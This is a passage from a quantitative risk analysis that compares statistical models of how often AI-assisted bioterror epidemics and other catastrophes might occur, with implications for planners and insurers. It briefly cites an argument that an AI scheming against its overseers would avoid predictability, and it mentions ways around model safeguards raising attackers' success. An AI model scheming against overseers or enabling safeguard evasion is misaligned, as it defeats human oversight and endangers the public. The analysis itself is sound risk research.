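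Multiplying down each column and adding the results gives 0.0077 attacks a year, or about one every 130 years. Righetti puts the chance that an attack causes an epidemic at about 20%, which makes the risk of an epidemic 0.15% a year. This matches the median of his simulations (90% range 0.02–1.4%). The PhDs account for about three-quarters of this risk, although they make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model.

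Righetti bases his estimate of deaths on the record of natural epidemics. He uses an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The average depends heavily on the largest epidemics. Most of the estimates he compares lie between 1 million and 4.5 million, but they fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

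The weakest input is the share of people who would try to cause an epidemic. Righetti found about two past cases in 30 years of people with science degrees who might have attempted one if they had been able to, which suggests roughly 0.01 attempts per million people a year. As a rough comparison, he uses attempts to assassinate US presidents, which are about 0.1 per million Americans a year. In a survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records, the answers for biology PhDs ranged from about 1 to 100 per million. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question, and he gives the survey less weight. Raising the figure for PhDs from 0.3 to 1 per million would nearly triple the baseline.

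The historical record can't show which annual rate is right. The chance of seeing no such epidemic in 50 years is 93% at a rate of 0.15% a year, and still 50% at 1.4%, the top of Righetti's range.

### What AI changes in the calculation

Righetti defines two tests that a future AI system might pass. It passes the first if a randomized trial finds that it enables an additional 10% of science graduates to complete a set virology exercise within three months. It passes the second if judges appointed by the US national security community give attack plans written with its help an average score of 7 out of 9. In an earlier study, teams using only the internet scored 3.5.

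If a system passes both tests and nobody adds safeguards, the estimated rate rises to about 1.0% a year (90% range 0.15–13%). The chance of laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% for science graduates, from 20% to 40% for PhDs, and to 1% for everyone else. Righetti also doubles the share of people outside the PhD group who would try, reasoning that a better chance of success would attract more of them. Without that doubling, the same multiplication gives about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Science graduates now account for about 60% of the risk, up from 20%.

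Righetti assumes that the planning help raises the chance of getting past practical obstacles, but that the newly capable attackers are less able on average than those who could have succeeded without AI. Righetti also assumes that these two effects roughly cancel, so the planning help has no net effect on the result.

Extrapolating from a trial to real attackers may overstate how often they would succeed. Righetti estimates that only about a third of people who make a serious attempt would keep going for three months. If laboratory success among science graduates rose by 3 percentage points instead of 10, the rate would be about 0.7% a year.

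In a further scenario, where AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses, Righetti raises the chance that an attack causes an epidemic to 30% and the average toll to 10 million. The rate rises only to 1.3% a year, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

His central figures are medians, which understate the risk for any single year. When the rate is uncertain, the probability of an epidemic in the coming year is close to the average of the plausible rates. If the uncertainty is roughly log-normal, that average is about 0.35% at baseline and 2.6% with help with laboratory work and planning. Average expected deaths are likewise about four times the medians of 2,000 and 14,000 a year.

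Six subject experts and five of the forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1% a year at baseline (0.01–1%) and 0.6% with AI help (0.1–3.3%). The reviewers had read Righetti's draft, including his numbers, before answering, so their estimates are weaker support for his than they appear. Even after seeing the same numbers, some reviewers gave 90% ranges for the same input that did not overlap.

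The 1.0% figure applies only to a system that has passed both tests, and Righetti does not say how likely that is. Neither a high score on a biology benchmark nor a developer's decision to add safeguards as a precaution shows that a system has passed. To apply the figure to the models of 2026, a forecaster needs results from trials like the ones Righetti describes.

### Imitation and shared causes in the GovAI model

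Righetti's calculation adds up many small chances spread over a large population, which is the standard justification for a Poisson process. It has no term for imitation, so the share of people who attempt an attack does not depend on what happened the year before. Righetti does mention that terrorism comes in waves, that a publicised event could inspire copycats, and that news of a dangerous virus might prompt several attempts at once.

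The estimates do not count repeat attacks as separate events either. Righetti notes that an attacker might get several chances to release a virus, but he treats this only as making one attack more likely to succeed.

Two of the model's inputs involve shared causes, though the model does not treat them as shared. One is the AI system itself, which raises the rate for every potential attacker at once when it passes the tests, and forecasters can't know in advance when that will happen.

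The 20% chance that an attack causes an epidemic includes, as a factor, a 40% chance that any known virus within an attacker's reach could start one. Whether such a virus exists is a fact about biology that is the same for every attacker. If one exists, attacks succeed 2.5 times as often as the 20% average, and if none does, they all fail. Even without imitation, a forecaster who saw one attack succeed should therefore multiply the estimated rate of later epidemics by about 2.5, unless governments had made such attacks harder in the meantime.

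In the model, a publicised attack that made others more willing to imitate it would be much more dangerous after AI had spread the necessary skill. If only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their willingness to attempt an attack rises to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

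### Events missing from the list

Righetti estimates the risk from one kind of attack and leaves out larger groups, states and non-contagious weapons. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues are concerned with everything an estimate like this leaves out. They propose a procedure for estimating how often AI will cause a catastrophe, but don't give an estimate.

The paper takes the model described in the first section, a compound Poisson process, and extends it to a Lévy process, a random path whose changes over separate periods are independent and, for periods of equal length, have the same distribution. For each type of catastrophe, the position of the path at time t is

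X(t) = at + σW(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)).

The first term is a steady trend. The second is Brownian motion, a continuous random fluctuation, scaled by σ. The terms in brackets are the losses from the N(t) catastrophes up to time t, each of which makes the path jump downwards.

The extension allows for gradual changes in risk and lets an analyst sum many types of catastrophe, but it keeps nearly all of the original assumptions. It still assumes that catastrophes of each type arrive independently at a constant rate and that their sizes are independent draws from one distribution. Carpenter and colleagues also assume that the average loss is finite, which rules out a power law with α of 2 or below. They judge an estimate partly by its variance, which would be a problem even with the exponent of 2.4 found for terrorism, because the variance is then infinite.

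The paper gives one argument for memoryless arrivals, which is that an AI system scheming against its overseers would avoid becoming predictable. This argument does not apply to human attackers. The paper lists as a limitation that real events are "more likely to be self-exciting" and gives the example of a series of attacks after someone discovers a new exploit or AI reaches a new level of capability. That example fits a shared-cause process better than a self-exciting one.

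Carpenter and colleagues think choosing a process is easier than anticipating the events themselves. An analyst can assign a probability only to an event that someone has thought of, and they expect many harms from AI to be ones that nobody has imagined. They use Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of treating the worst event on record as the worst that can happen.

One proposal is to have one team write detailed fictional catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the rate and cost of each. The US Treasury already does something similar when it asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radiological attack on Atlanta. The separation is meant to keep the underwriters from overestimating a catastrophe's probability because its story is vivid.

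Overlooking a type of catastrophe makes an estimate of yearly losses too low. If the catastrophe has a yearly rate λ and an average loss ξ, and an analyst who does not use the procedure has a probability π of thinking of it, the analyst underestimates the yearly loss by (1 − π)λξ on average. With a rate of one in a thousand years, an average loss of $100 billion and π = 0.25, the shortfall is $75 million a year.

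The formula assumes that the underwriters' estimates of λ and ξ are correct on average, which nobody can check because the events have never happened. Scenarios can also overlap. If writers produce ten versions of the same attack and the underwriters estimate a rate for each, adding those rates counts the same risk ten times.

### Expert forecasts

People can estimate the probability of a catastrophe without listing the scenarios that could cause it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, forecasters with strong records ("superforecasters") and the general public. Respondents estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.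 Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

The experts' answers are close to what a Poisson process would give. A constant rate of 4% a year implies a 32% chance of at least one event by the end of 2035 and a 62% chance by the end of 2050. The experts thought that, if an event happened, there was an even chance of it happening by 2035, which implies 31%. But medians from separate questions need not be exactly consistent. The question also concerns only the first event, so the answers can't be used to estimate whether a second would follow quickly.

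The survey also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, these medians imply a rate of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that afterwards, so the experts do not expect a constant rate over the century. The forecasts cover every way AI might cause such a catastrophe, not just misuse.

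Some respondents expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything on this scale could happen. An early event would then make later ones less likely, the opposite of a self-exciting process, and a high rate of small events need not imply a high rate of very large ones.

### Heavy tails as an assumption

Two papers from 2025 build heavy tails directly into models of AI risk. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a system controlled by a single varying quantity, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards. Losses are zero until that quantity crosses a critical level, when the system jumps to a harmful new state. Perrier argues that the losses will have a tail like a power law.

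The conclusion that losses follow a power law also requires the distance past the critical level to follow one. If the loss grows as that distance raised to the power q, and the chance of a distance greater than z falls as z^(−k), then the chance of a loss greater than y falls as y^(−k/q), which is a power law. If large distances are exponentially rare, the losses do not follow a power law, however sudden the jump. The proof also switches between losses that are largest just past the critical level and losses that grow with distance from it, which behave very differently. The model uses no data and does not estimate a frequency.

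*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a practical method for analysts who have no data on an AI system. They start with the loss distribution of a similar system that does not use AI. With a small probability ε, the model replaces the ordinary loss with a draw from a heavy-tailed generalized Pareto distribution. It can also link losses at different stages of a process with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions and sets how strongly the losses depend on each other. Perrier illustrates the method with a delivery business rather than a case of misuse.

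The heavy tail in this model is an assumption, because experts have to supply both ε and the shape parameter ξ until there are enough data to estimate them. ξ affects the chance of an extreme loss far more than ε does. Halving ε halves that chance, while raising ξ from 0.5 to 1 makes a loss of 1,000 times the scale parameter about 250 times as likely.

### Causal steps compared with extrapolated tails

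Extending the power laws fitted to past terrorism gave a rate of roughly 0.0002% a year for attacks that kill a million people, or 0.007% using international attacks alone. Righetti's baseline of 0.15% is about 650 times the first figure and 20 times the second. Most of this gap exists because his threshold is 10,000 deaths rather than a million.

The next table compares the estimates at the same thresholds. Righetti gives no rate for epidemics that kill more than a million people, so the last entry is a rough calculation. If his range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths describes a log-normal distribution of death tolls, half of the epidemics kill more than a million people. Under the power law that Corral fitted to past epidemics, extended down to 10,000 deaths, about a fifth do.

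| Yearly rate of attacks | At least 10,000 deaths | At least 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, all terrorism | 0.15% | 0.0002% |
| Power law, international terrorism | 0.5% | 0.007% |
| GovAI baseline, epidemics caused by lone actors | 0.15% | 0.03–0.08% |

At 10,000 deaths, the first power law matches Righetti's rate and the second gives a higher one. The close match is partly luck. The power laws cover every kind of terrorism between 1968 and 2007, when the database recorded about 330 deadly attacks a year. With 5,000 attacks a year, closer to the level of the 2010s, the first power law would give about 2% instead of 0.15%.

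At a million deaths, a real gap remains between the GovAI model and the power laws, a factor of about 4 to 11 for international attacks and 130 to 330 for all attacks. The gap comes from how they treat severity. Under the power laws, attacks that kill a million people are 70 to 630 times rarer than attacks that kill 10,000. In the GovAI model they are only two to five times rarer, because an epidemic that has already killed 10,000 people can keep spreading without any more effort from the attacker.

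The best argument for extrapolation is that it starts from real attacks. The data already reflect the incompetence of many terrorists, their preference for familiar weapons and the work of the police, so nobody has to guess at these factors. Righetti has to estimate each one separately, and the errors multiply. If five inputs could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of 12.

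The causal model can include events that have not happened yet. The terrorism record contains no deliberate epidemic, and a curve fitted to it does not change when an AI system learns to teach laboratory skills. In Righetti's model, a forecaster can see which input that new ability changes and by how much. People who disagree with the result can also say which number they would replace.

For a contagious weapon, the second argument is stronger, even though Righetti's figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. Extrapolation remains the better method for bombings and shootings, at least up to a few thousand deaths. A forecaster can add the two rates to get a total, since they cover almost entirely different attacks. At a million deaths, nearly all of that total would come from the biological estimate, which depends on judgments about how many people would want to start an epidemic.

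## Recalculating the frequency under each model

If a future AI system passed both of Righetti's tests and nobody added safeguards, his median estimate implies about one epidemic per century caused by a lone actor, or 0.1 per decade. How these epidemics are distributed over time has a small effect on the chance of at least one in ten years, but a large effect on the chance of two or more.

### The same average under different models

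If the rate is known and constant, the Poisson probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%. The chance of exactly one is 0.1 × exp(−0.1), or 9.0%, which leaves 0.5% for two or more.

A forecaster who is unsure of the rate can give it a probability distribution, usually a gamma distribution because the calculations are simple. Atwood's *Constrained Noninformative Priors* (1994), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommends a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 0.5 for analysts who have a rough idea of the average rate and know little else. If the average is 0.1 events a decade, its 90% range is 0.0004 to 0.38.

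If the expected number of catastrophes has a gamma distribution with shape k and mean m, the chance of no catastrophe is (k/(k+m))^k. With k = 0.5 and m = 0.1, this is the square root of 5/6, or 91.3%. Multiplying this chance by km/(k+m) gives the chance of exactly one, 7.6%. The chance of at least one is 8.7%, slightly lower than before, and the chance of two or more is 1.1%, more than twice as high as before. Part of the average now comes from cases where the rate is high and several catastrophes are likely.

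The calculation is similar when catastrophes share a cause. Suppose nine decades in ten have an expected count of 0.05 catastrophes, and one in ten has 0.55 because attackers gain a new capability. The average is still 0.1. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 8.6% and the chance of two or more is 1.2%, almost the same as in the gamma example.

For a self-exciting process, suppose the branching ratio *among catastrophes* is 0.3. The average cluster then contains 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43, catastrophes, so clusters must start at a rate of 0.07 a decade to keep the expected total at 0.1. *Conditional Uniformity and Hawkes Processes* (2022) explains that the number of events in a cluster follows the Borel distribution, in which the chance of exactly j events is

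exp(−nj) (nj)^(j−1) / j!.

With n = 0.3, 74% of clusters contain one catastrophe, 16% contain two and the rest contain more. *On some compound distributions with Borel summands* (2014) applies the same distribution to an insurance claim and the further claims that result from it.

The chance of at least one catastrophe is the chance of at least one cluster, 1 − exp(−0.07), or 6.8%. Exactly one catastrophe requires exactly one cluster with a single event, which has a chance of 0.07 × exp(−0.07) × exp(−0.3), or 4.8%. That leaves a 1.9% chance of two or more, four times the Poisson figure. With n = 0.1 instead, the chance of at least one would be 8.6% and the chance of two or more would be 1.2%, close to the results for an uncertain rate.

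This calculation assumes that every cluster finishes within the decade. *Exact asymptotics of ruin probabilities with linear Hawkes arrivals* (2023) treats insurance claims as clusters of this kind and notes that the later claims in a cluster come after a delay. If imitators needed many years to prepare, some clusters would extend into the next decade, and the results for a single decade would be closer to those of a Poisson process.

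Keeping the total at 0.1 makes sense if the estimate comes from a historical count, which already includes any imitators. An estimate built from the steps an attacker must take may cover only people who act on their own initiative, in which case imitators have to be added. If 0.1 is only the background rate, the expected total rises to 0.14. The chance of at least one catastrophe is still 9.5%, as in the Poisson process, because only a background event can start a cluster. The chance of two or more is 2.8%.

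### A rate that grows

All of these differences are small compared with the effect of a rising rate. If the rate starts at 1% a year and doubles every two years, it reaches 32% a year by the end of the decade. The expected number of catastrophes is the area under this curve:

0.01 × (2/ln 2) × (2⁵ − 1) = 0.89.

The process is still Poisson, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.89), or 59%, and the chance of two or more is 23%. Just over half of the expected catastrophes fall in the last two years.

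| Model | Expected number in ten years | At least one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, known constant rate | 0.10 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Uncertain rate (gamma, shape 0.5) | 0.10 | 8.7% | 1.1% |
| Shared cause, one bad decade in ten | 0.10 | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-exciting, n = 0.3, same total | 0.10 | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Self-exciting, n = 0.3, same background | 0.14 | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| Poisson, rate doubles every two years | 0.89 | 59% | 23% |

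The result also depends on whether the rate grows smoothly or in steps. If it starts at 1% and doubles in a single step every two years, the expected number of catastrophes over the decade is 0.62 and the chance of at least one is 46%. The growth has to stop at some point. If smooth doubling continued for another ten years, the second decade would have about 29 expected catastrophes. A forecaster who assumes growth should therefore state when and why it ends.

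A forecaster may not know whether the rate will grow. If a constant 1% rate and the doubling rate are equally likely, the chance of at least one catastrophe is the average of 9.5% and 59%, or 34%. The forecast then depends mostly on the probability of growth and hardly at all on whether catastrophes cluster.

### Why clusters of attacks rarely become clusters of catastrophes

The formula used earlier for large data breaches also shows why terrorist attacks can be highly clustered while catastrophes are almost independent. To derive it, suppose that the number of attacks in some period, N, has mean M and dispersion index F, and that each attack independently has probability q of being catastrophic. This kind of random selection is called thinning.

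Harremoës, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2009), in *Thinning, Entropy and the Law of Thin Numbers*, show that thinning multiplies the average of N(N − 1) by q². This quantity counts ordered pairs of attacks, and a pair remains only if both attacks are catastrophic. The variance of any count is the average of N(N − 1), plus the mean, minus the square of the mean. For all attacks, the variance is FM, so the average of N(N − 1) is M² + (F − 1)M. For catastrophes, it is q²M² + q²(F − 1)M. Their mean is qM, so their variance is qM + q²(F − 1)M. Dividing by the mean gives their dispersion index:

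1 + q(F − 1).

Clauset and Woodard estimated q at 0.000027 for attacks that kill at least 2,749 people. Even with extreme clustering, such as an F of 100 from a self-exciting process with a branching ratio of 0.9, the index for catastrophes is only 1 + 0.000027 × 99, or 1.003. If the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1, this clustering raises the chance of two or more from 0.47% to about 0.48%.

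The result depends heavily on the severity threshold. The next table uses the finding that 7.5% of deadly attacks kill at least ten people, and a power law with α = 2.4 for the death tolls of those attacks.

| Deaths needed to count | Share of deadly attacks | Dispersion index if F = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5% | 8.4 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.012% | 1.01 |
| 2,749 | 0.0027% | 1.003 |

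A model therefore needs to include clustering for attacks that kill ten people, but not for attacks that kill thousands if severities are independent. The result also explains why Clauset and Woodard could use a fixed number of attacks in each forecast scenario. They say that treating the number as a Poisson count would refine the forecasts "slightly".

Research on nuclear accidents has found a similar pattern. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2012), Escobar Rangel and Lévêque rejected independence for core meltdowns and found stronger dependence between years in a broader list of 67 accidents. They expected the largest releases of radiation to look independent. *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2014), by the same authors, also found that independence fails once the definition includes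 less serious accidents. They suggest that the worst accidents depend on particular local conditions. Thinning would produce the same pattern even if the worst accidents did not differ in this way, and so would having too little data, since only Chernobyl and Fukushima count as major accidents.

Thinning does not remove the effect of an uncertain rate or a shared cause that lasts the whole period. A burst of ten attacks will hardly ever contain two catastrophes, but a decade with ten times as many attacks as usual should have ten times as many catastrophes. Harremoës and colleagues show that a negative binomial count, which results from a Poisson process with a gamma-distributed rate, remains negative binomial after thinning.

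The formula gives the same answer because F is very large in such a case. At q = 0.000027, an expected 0.1 catastrophes requires about 3,700 deadly attacks in the decade. If the rate of attacks has a gamma distribution with shape 0.5, F is about 7,400 and the index for catastrophes is 1.2, as in the first gamma example. A forecaster should therefore find out what produces a high F before dismissing it.

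### When severity depends on other attacks

The thinning result holds only if the chance that an attack is catastrophic is independent of all the other attacks. The sizes must be independent of the history of earlier events, which Reinhart calls being "unpredictable", and must not affect how many attacks come later.

The first condition fails when attackers copy methods. Suppose each attack directly triggers an average of 0.9 more. If the triggered attacks have the usual severities, a catastrophe leads on average to nine further attacks, of which 0.00024 are catastrophes. But if a third of the attacks that a catastrophe directly triggers are also catastrophic, the branching ratio among catastrophes is 0.3. That requires imitators of a catastrophe to be about 12,000 times as likely as ordinary attackers to cause one. This is implausible for bombings, whose death tolls depend heavily on luck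 and the target, but more plausible for pathogens, if the first attack shows others which pathogen works.

If a shared capability (such as a new AI model or a way around its safeguards) raises q, the chance of success, for many attackers at once, catastrophes can cluster even if the number of attacks stays the same. The example with one bad decade in ten could describe this. The number of attacks may also change over the same period. Righetti cites an increase in jihadist attacks in Western countries from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s.

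A catastrophe could also trigger far more attacks than a small attack does, as large earthquakes trigger more aftershocks. This effect would have to be very strong to matter, because even 1,000 extra ordinary attacks would include only 0.027 catastrophes on average. A catastrophe could also make later attacks more severe, for example by exhausting hospitals, or less severe, for example by prompting governments to improve their defences.

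The self-exciting example with n = 0.3 therefore assumes that one catastrophe causes others, which goes well beyond the usual finding that terrorist attacks cluster. The evidence from mass killings is compatible with branching ratios of 0.1 to 0.3, but nobody has measured a ratio for events that kill thousands.

### After a first catastrophe

Suppose the only catastrophe in a decade happens at its end. If the process is Poisson with a known rate, the forecast for the next decade remains 0.1, because a forecaster who was already certain of the rate would treat the event as bad luck and learn nothing from it.

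In the gamma example, the forecaster uses the data to update the estimated rate. Atwood's prior, the distribution held before seeing the data, is equivalent to having seen half an event in a time of 1/(2λ), where λ is the average rate. With λ = 0.1 a decade, this is half an event in five decades. One event in the next decade brings the total to 1.5 events in six decades, or 0.25 a decade. A quiet decade would instead lower the estimate to 0.5/6, or 0.083, so one catastrophe changes it much more than one quiet decade does.

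The estimate depends heavily on the prior. Atwood also describes the standard prior for an analyst with no idea of the average, which is equivalent to having observed half an event in zero time. It would give an estimate of 0.5 catastrophes a decade after one decade without any, and 1.5 after a decade with one. Atwood's own prior avoids such extreme estimates, but the forecaster has to supply a believable average.

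In the self-exciting example, the catastrophe itself raises the rate. If the delays before triggered catastrophes are exponentially distributed with an average of six months, the catastrophe adds 0.3/0.5, or 0.6 a year, to the background rate of 0.007, so the rate jumps to 0.607. If no other catastrophe follows, the rate falls to about 0.09 after a year and 0.02 after two. The expected number of catastrophes in the next decade is 0.1 plus the 0.43 that this catastrophe triggers directly or indirectly.

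| Model | Expected in the next decade, just after the catastrophe | Same, after five more quiet years | Chance of another within a year of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, known rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1% |
| Uncertain rate | 0.25 | 0.23 | 2.5% |
| Self-exciting, n = 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 23% |

After a first catastrophe, the model with an uncertain rate gives a moderately higher estimate that stays high for decades. In the self-exciting model, the estimate rises much more at first but soon falls back. A forecaster who thinks both effects are possible should raise the short-term forecast sharply and the long-term forecast by less. These calculations leave out government responses, which might make a second catastrophe less likely.

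Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compared several models in this way after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In a Poisson model with a constant rate per reactor, the accident raised the estimated rate of core meltdowns by 8%. A model with a gamma prior gave almost the same result. The increase is far smaller than in the example above because a tenth meltdown adds little information to data that already contained nine.

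If the rate is allowed to fall steadily over time, the estimate before Fukushima is much lower, and the accident more than triples it. The paper's preferred model lets the rate drift and discounts old data, so that each year's data count about 81% as much as the next year's. For this model, the abstract reports a tenfold increase after Fukushima, but the results table shows a 44-fold one. Applying the updating rule by hand gives about 41-fold, close to the table's figure. The increase is so large because, by 2010, the nine earlier meltdowns together counted for only about a fortieth of a new one.

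The same accident thus raised the estimated frequency by 8% under one model and roughly 40-fold under the other. The 8% is too low if reactors have become safer, because that model treats accidents from the 1960s as fully relevant to modern reactors. The 40-fold increase rests almost entirely on a single event. Forecasts of AI misuse face the same problem, because capabilities and safeguards change quickly. A forecaster who gives old data full weight will react too little to a first catastrophe, while one who gives them very little weight may overreact.

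### Applying the models to GovAI's range

Righetti's estimates show how much an uncertain rate can matter. For the case with AI help, the log-normal mean given earlier, 2.6% a year, is about two and a half times his median. That log-normal was fitted to the full width of his 90% range, but the upper half of the range is longer than the lower half, even on a logarithmic scale. Fitting to the lower half alone gives a mean of about twice the median, and fitting to the upper half alone gives just over three times.

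The forecaster should average the chance of a catastrophe within a decade over the whole range of rates, because using only the median or the mean rate gives the wrong answer.

| Estimate | Chance in ten years | Using the median rate | Using the mean rate | Averaged over all rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | At least one | 1.5% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Baseline | Two or more | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.2% |
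| With AI help | At least one | 10% | 23% | 17% |
| With AI help | Two or more | 0.5% | 2.9% | 4.7% |

With AI help, the median rate understates the chance of at least one epidemic by nearly half and the chance of two or more by a factor of nine. The mean rate overstates the chance of at least one, because it is raised partly by rates so high that an epidemic is almost certain anyway.

A similar correction changes the reviewers' estimate of the frequency with AI help from a median of 0.6% a year to a mean of about 1.1%. Their 90% range runs from the median of their lower bounds to the median of their upper bounds, so it leaves out much of their disagreement.

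Such wide ranges are reasonable for attacks that rarely become public. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a plant poison. US public records suggest about 0.3 incidents a year, but some experts he consulted felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

The first epidemic would also change these estimates. If one occurred in the first decade and the forecaster treated it only as evidence about a constant rate, the expected number of epidemics in the next decade would rise from 0.26 to 0.46 with AI help. At baseline it would rise from 0.035 to 0.12, a larger proportional change because an epidemic would be more surprising. The increase would be larger if the attack also showed that a virus within reach of lone actors can start an epidemic. After a decade with AI help and no epidemic, the expected number would fall from 0.26 to 0.15.

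### Planning, insurance and reserves

A government needs the mean number of catastrophes to compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents. Clustering affects this comparison only if preventing one catastrophe also prevents its imitations. In that case, with n = 0.3, preventing one background catastrophe prevents 1.43 catastrophes on average, including the background one.

Emergency planners also need to know how likely it is that a second catastrophe will happen before they replace the medicines and equipment used in the first. If restocking takes a year, the chance is 1% with a known Poisson rate and 23% in the self-exciting example. A planner who sees a 10% chance that catastrophes inspire imitation, as the self-exciting model assumes, would estimate about 3%, three times the Poisson figure.

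Insurers usually limit how much they pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes per-claim limits far below a policy's overall limit, along with exclusions for war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A limit removes the heavy tail from the insurer's losses, so the number of events matters more. If an insurer pays at most $1 billion per catastrophe and holds $1 billion in reserve, the reserve is too small only if two or more catastrophes occur. In the examples with an average of 0.1 catastrophes, the chance of two or more is 0.5% under the Poisson model and 1.9% with self-excitation.

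The losses above the limit fall on victims and governments, and their size depends mostly on the severity distribution. Zhu (2013), in *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Processes with Non-Stationary Arrivals and Subexponential Claims*, shows that an earlier result by Klüppelberg and Mikosch applies to self-exciting arrivals and to some shared-cause processes. When severities are independent, heavy-tailed and have a finite mean, the chance that total losses exceed their average by a very large amount x is approximately

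expected number of events × chance that one event exceeds x.

Clustering does not appear in this formula. A very large total almost always comes from one enormous event, because many events at once are much rarer.

Clustering raises the chance of extreme total losses much more when the loss distribution has a thin tail. Suppose the average number of catastrophes is 0.1, and a total loss counts as extreme if it exceeds ten times the average loss from one event. If losses are exponential, the simplest case that Carpenter and colleagues mention, self-excitation with n = 0.3 makes an extreme total more than 20 times as likely as under Poisson. If losses follow a power law with α = 2.4, it raises the chance by only about 15%. A forecaster who has already included a heavy tail therefore has less need to model clustering when setting reserves against extreme losses.

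Zhu also considers an insurer that collects premiums at a steady rate and starts with a large reserve. The chance that it ever runs out of money depends on the arrival process only through ρ, the ratio of average claims to premiums. This chance is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ). If the insurer charges 25% more than its average claims, ρ is 0.8 and ρ/(1 − ρ) is 4.

An uncertain rate can still exhaust the insurer's reserve, because this result assumes that the number of claims per year settles to a known average. Suppose the insurer sets its premium 25% above the claims implied by the median of GovAI's range with AI help. If the true rate is 2.5 times the median, average claims are twice the premiums and the reserve eventually runs out. The log-normal gives a 43% chance that the true rate is high enough for average claims to exceed the premiums.

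The formula also fails if the mean severity is infinite, as it would be with the exponent of 1.93 for international terrorism or with the power laws fitted to epidemics. Any real loss has some upper limit, but the premium then depends mainly on where the insurer sets that limit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which discusses insurance for AI agents, warns that if the tails are heavy enough, each new policy can add exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums.

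An insurer is worse off when a single event affects many policyholders. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* considers the failure of an AI model that many insured firms use, and concludes that no plausible customer would pay a premium high enough to cover the largest correlated loss.

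## What data could tell the models apart

Planners and insurers would gain a lot from knowing which model is right, but catastrophes are too rare to show this. Most of the evidence has to come from smaller or earlier events, and it is only as reliable as the assumption that links those events to catastrophes.

### How little catastrophes themselves can teach

Suppose a forecaster thinks the rate of epidemics caused by lone actors is either 0.15% a year, Righetti's baseline, or 1.05%, his unrounded estimate with AI help. The probability of T years without an epidemic is exp(−0.0015T) at the lower rate and exp(−0.0105T) at the higher one, so such a period multiplies the odds of the higher rate by exp(−0.009T). Five years without an epidemic would lower those odds by only about 4%. Lowering them tenfold would take ln(10)/0.009, or about 256 years, and the calculation holds only if AI and its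 safeguards stay the same throughout.

An epidemic would be much more informative, because it would multiply the odds that the higher rate is correct by seven. But even at that rate, the average wait for one is 95 years.

Catastrophes provide just as little evidence about clustering. In the previous section's example, the chance of a second catastrophe within a year of the first was 1% for a Poisson process with a known rate and 23% for a self-exciting process with n = 0.3. A second catastrophe within the year would therefore favor self-excitation by 23 to 1, although a shared cause could also explain it. A year without one would favor the Poisson process by only 1.3 to 1. Reaching ten to one for the Poisson process would take about nine catastrophes, each followed by a quiet year, or about 900 years at one catastrophe per century.

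### Data for the tail

With α = 2.4 and m = 50 attacks in the tail, the standard error of the exponent, (α − 1)/√m, is 0.2. If the tail starts at ten deaths, an error of 0.2 changes the estimated chance of a million deaths by a factor of ten.

A forecaster could test whether AI has made the tail heavier by comparing new attacks with the 994 in Clauset and Woodard's tail. The table shows roughly how many new attacks with ten or more deaths would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a change from α = 2.4 at the 5% significance level.

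| Exponent of the new attacks | New attacks needed |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 460 |
| 2.0 | 54 |
| 1.9 | 27 |

At the rate of the 2010s, terrorists worldwide would carry out about 400 attacks of this size a year, so collecting 460 would take a little over a year. But if only a few of them depended on AI, the overall exponent would change much less than the exponent for those few. A forecaster would do better to study AI-enabled attacks separately, but nobody has a usable count of them.

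The shape of the tail is harder to establish than its exponent. When Clauset and Woodard tested their method on simulated data that followed a power law, its estimates were on average only a few percent off with 100 or more events. Real attacks may not follow a power law, and 547 attacks in the tail were not enough to distinguish one from a log-normal, which fit better by 0.28 standard errors. A real difference would grow, in standard errors, with the square root of the number of attacks. If the observed difference per attack is the true one, reaching 1.96 standard errors would take about 27,000 attacks, which is (1.96/0.278)² or 50 times as many, and nearly 70 years of attacks at the rate of the 2010s. The stretched exponential fit worse than the power law by 0.77 standard errors, and by the same calculation, rejecting it would take about 3,500 attacks. Both figures are rough, because the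 observed differences are small enough to be chance.

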